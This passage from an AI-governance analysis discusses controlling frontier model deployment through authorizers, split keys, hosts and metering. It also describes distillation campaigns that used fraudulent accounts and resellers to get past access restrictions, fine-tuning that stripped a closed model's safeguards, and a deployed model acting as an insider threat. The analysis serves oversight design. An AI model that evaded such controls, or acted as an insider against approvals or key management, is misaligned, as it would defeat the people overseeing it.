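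Some developers would keep a spare copy of the weights that works without the keys, because if the key holders lost their keys, the developer would lose a model that may have cost $1 billion. This seems prudent, but a later chief executive could use the copy to deploy the model without the authorizer's approval.

Inspectors can't prove that they have logged every checkpoint, so they should also make a hidden copy hard to use. Running one on a large scale takes chips, electricity and staff who know about it. Inspectors can compare the developer's list of jobs with what its machines are doing, and a law could reward employees who report an undeclared model. These measures would probably expose a secret program that used a tenth of a data center, but they are much weaker against a small one. Two eight-chip machines could run Kimi K3, and their 16 chips would be 0.016% of the total for a developer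 with 100,000. Sixteen chips would be too few to serve the public but enough to search one rival's network for flaws.

#### Training the model again

A developer's staff know which data they used, which settings worked and which experiments failed. They can train a nearly equivalent model without stealing a file, at the same company or a new employer. If a developer spent $2 billion on experiments and $1 billion on the final run (invented figures), someone who remembered the experiments' results could avoid spending most of the $2 billion.

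An authorizer can attach its approval to a model's abilities instead of to one set of weights, so that any comparable model needs a new application, whoever trained it. Cloud companies would have to report large training runs so that the authorizer knew about them, but this would still miss runs in countries outside the arrangement. A government could restrict where staff may work after they leave, but that would place a heavy burden on people who have done nothing wrong, and it might drive them to leave sooner.

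#### Distillation through an approved interface

A company can distill a model using only many of its answers, without its weights or training recipe. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Outsiders have also distilled developers' models covertly, on a very large scale.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger campaigns. The counts in the table are minimums.

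| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | 23 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million |
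| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 860 a day per account, which a busy software company might also send. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

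Anthropic had earlier put Alibaba's campaign at 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to the Lawfare article "America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem". The two counts cover overlapping but different periods, so it is unclear how much of the fivefold increase came from growth in the campaign and how much from exchanges Anthropic had missed the first time.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls on chips, so it has an interest in its account being believed. Others have given similar accounts. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In September, three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation and wrote that the practice had greatly shortened the companies'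 development times and lowered their costs.

According to the agencies' advisory, DeepSeek was distilling GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. The evidence that companies copied outputs on a huge scale is strong, but it is less certain how much of their models' ability came from this copying.

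The advisory also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, anyone can now download a model with some of the abilities of Fable 5, which the Commerce Department took offline in June. An authorizer should therefore assume that approving a public release also lets competitors copy some of the model's abilities.

Developers are getting better at preventing this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced in October that early evidence showed new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 15 million, almost as many as the three companies in the February report collected in total. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Even that may be useful, because Anthropic's own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than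 these campaigns collected. The US agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but a legitimate customer who was wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing it.

Limiting who can use the model works better. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public. An authorizer could approve the most capable models only for identified customers and cap how much output each receives. An approved customer could still resell its access, and everyone else would have to wait for access.

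#### Open-weight rivals

Custody of a model also matters less once somebody publishes the weights of another that is about as good. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. The gap used to be wider. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

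The lag seems longer for some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a test whose questions they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide to real ability.

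A lag of a few months can mean a substantial difference in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they could complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models could. When the best closed model could manage a 12-hour task, the best open model could manage one of about seven hours.

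Most of these estimates compare models that are already public, so the time a model spends in private must be added to them. If approval took 82 days from the end of training and an open rival followed 93 days after release, custody would protect the model's abilities for 175 days, or nearly six months. In that case, a safeguard that takes ten years to break would add little protection over one that takes two.

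Whether six months is worth the trouble depends on the danger. If a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, hospitals can use the time to fix them. If the worry is that one group could dominate others by having the best model, custody remains useful because the leader moves on to a better model before rivals match the current one. The authorizer then has to control each new model but can worry less about the old ones.

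As models get cheaper to run, more people can use one whose weights are public. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites 2025 estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and about 40-fold on mid-range tests. At the 40-fold rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $25,000 in a year. Gomes points out that the cost of running models is falling more steeply than the cost of training them. The number of organizations that can run last year's frontier model is therefore likely to grow much faster than the number that can train a new one.

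An authorizer in one country cannot stop a company in another from publishing its own model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges that nobody can close an open-weight model again and asks developers to set more cautious thresholds before release. But the framework is voluntary, and Anthropic says Z.AI was distilling the cyber abilities of American models before it released GLM-5.3. Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capabilities.

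The authorizer can at least use a frontier model's lead over open-weight models to give defenders early access. It should save its refusals for uses where a few months' lead makes a real difference, because a customer who is refused an ordinary use can probably do the same thing elsewhere. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people toward tools that nobody monitors. Those tools are good and cheap; in September, Mozilla listed an open-weight model two points behind Fable 5 on a general index, at 30% of the price.

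### Approval that controls very little

#### Internal deployment

An authorizer that reviews only releases would not review a developer's use of a model to build the next one, which may be a frontier model's most valuable use. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help develop training environments and research model designs, and that Zhipu had used it to score and filter training data. Those companies used fraudulent accounts, but a developer's own staff can simply log in. If an authorizer refused to let a developer release one model, the developer could use it to train a successor and apply for approval of that instead.

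The best remedy is to count staff use as deployment and have hardware or outside examiners meter the output. How well this works depends heavily on the size of the testing allowance. Suppose an authorizer allows 200 testers a million tokens each per day for 30 days, or 6 billion tokens in total. A copy of the model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 259 million in that time. The allowance would support about 23 copies running continuously for a month, which is enough to be useful for secret research but far short of a workforce of thousands.

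A meter does not show what the work is for. A program that tests the model may look much like one that trains its successor, and the people who best understand the difference work for the developer. Examiners would therefore have to read samples of the work and question the staff who ordered it.

#### Routine sign-off

An officer who handles 40 requests in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the officer sees a dangerous one about every 25 working days, and anyone who spent the rest of that time approving harmless requests would start to skim.

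Airport security services deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. An authorizer could similarly test its staff with invented applications and publish how many they caught. It should also let software approve the simplest requests, so that staff have time for the rest. However, invented applications only test for kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

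#### Tests that belong to the developer

An authorizer's approval provides little protection if the developer supplies all the evidence for it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that developers currently sort their own models into risk levels, which is fast but has no independent verification. They propose that an independent body certify the levels. Adding more authorizers does not replace that body, because one error in a shared test report can mislead them all, just as one altered website misled Bybit's signers.

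The authorizer should run its own tests on the developer's machines and choose the questions itself. It also has to test the model that will actually be deployed. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers compromised the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. An authorizer that approved the original model and the fine-tuning service would also have approved such variants, even if it had never examined them. Testing every variant for dangerous abilities would help, though tests can miss abilities that a model has.

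A capable model that the developer or the authorizer uses for its own work may itself act as an insider threat, so neither should let it check approvals or manage keys by itself.

#### Emergencies that do not end

An urgent overnight patch or an attack on a power grid may need approval within hours. A good arrangement has to allow for that, but emergency approval can become routine. Ten consecutive 72-hour permissions would keep a deployment running for a month without the normal procedure. Each renewal looks harmless because the previous one did no damage, and by the end of the month customers depend on the deployment.

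An authorizer can limit the use of emergency permissions by capping how many it grants each year, publishing each one afterwards and requiring a full review before the second renewal. Staff should also confirm urgent requests through a separate channel, since a false emergency is a good way to get past a careful person. The Bangladesh Bank thieves took advantage of a weekend when few people were at work. But a real emergency might outlast these limits, and officials would then probably find a way to extend them.

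#### One government that can compel everyone

Suppose any three of five key holders can authorize a use, and each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt. There are ten ways to pick three holders from five, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Including the cases with four or five corrupt holders, the chance that enough are corrupt to collude is about 0.12%.

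If there is also a 2% chance that a single authority compels all five, the risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%, roughly 18 times as high. Recruiting more honest people in the same country would hardly change the risk, because the 2% chance remains however many are recruited.

The US government could realistically defeat separation by sending orders to an American developer, host and trustee at the same time. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two models with a single letter. That letter stopped a use, and an order to permit one would be harder to justify in law, but a determined government could still try.

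This risk can be reduced by placing the key holders so that no government can compel three of them. If the authority in the example can compel only two, it still needs at least one of the other three to be corrupt, and there is a 14% chance of that. The total risk of abuse falls to about 0.4%. The holders would have to be independent in practice as well as located in different jurisdictions.

Even if the keys are spread among several holders, a government with the data center on its territory could seize it and attack the hardware, whose protection is weak against a state with physical access. Putting machines in several countries leaves each government less to seize, but it also increases the number of governments that could seize some of them.

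### Good uses that nobody can start

#### Deadlock

The rules that prevent abuse can also block legitimate uses. In the table, each holder still has a 5% chance of being corrupt, and now also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate use.

| Approvals needed | Abuse if holders are independent | Abuse with a 2% chance of common compulsion | Good uses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder, acting alone | 5% | 6.9% | 10% |
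| Both of two | 0.25% | 2.2% | 19% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.86% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 41% |

Requiring approval from both of two holders blocks 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of good uses. The three-of-five rule blocks a good use only when at least three holders refuse, and it is also slightly safer. It costs more to run because it requires finding, training and paying five competent holders instead of two.

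Wrong refusals may not be independent either. After a serious accident with a different model, every holder might become cautious at once. A 5% chance of that would raise the share of good uses that the three-of-five rule blocks from 0.86% to 5.8%. Spreading the keys among countries can also block good uses. If a government ordered its two holders to refuse, the developer would need approval from all three of the others, and 27% of good uses would fail.

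An appeal to a court or review panel can break a deadlock. But a panel that can override the holders can authorize a use they all oppose, so whoever controls the panel can order such a use. It would be safer to let the panel order a new decision within days, by different people if necessary, and never to give it a key.

#### A custodian who wants more money

Once a developer depends on a host, the host can threaten to stop running the model. If the model earns $10 million a day and moving it elsewhere would take 30 days, the developer could lose $300 million, and might pay almost that much to avoid the interruption. A contract with a fixed fee and penalties for stopping reduces the temptation to make this threat, but a lawsuit to enforce it could easily take longer than 30 days.

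A second host with an encrypted copy and machines in reserve is better protection. If switching to it takes one day, the threat is worth only $10 million. But keeping enough chips idle for a frontier model is expensive, and the few companies that own that many chips may raise their prices together.

Key holders can make the same kind of threat. If two holders must both approve a deployment, either can block it and ask for something in return. If any three of five can approve it, one holder has no leverage unless two others also refuse. A government authorizer might want favors instead of money, such as priority for its own agencies. Published grounds for refusal would help the developer resist, but the developer may still give in quietly because it will soon need the same officials to approve its next model.

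#### Lost keys

If the key holders lose too many shares, nobody can decrypt the weights. Suppose each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing its share in a given year. If there are two shares and both are required, the chance of losing the key that year is about 4%. If any three of five shares are enough, it is about 1 in 13,000. Backing up the shares lowers the risk further, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

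The holders should also replace a missing share before more are lost. They can issue a new set of shares for the same key, but any three old shares would still work together, and an unauthorized person may obtain a lost one. If the weights are encrypted again under a new key, the old shares can't open the new file, but anyone who had copied the old file could still open it with three old shares.
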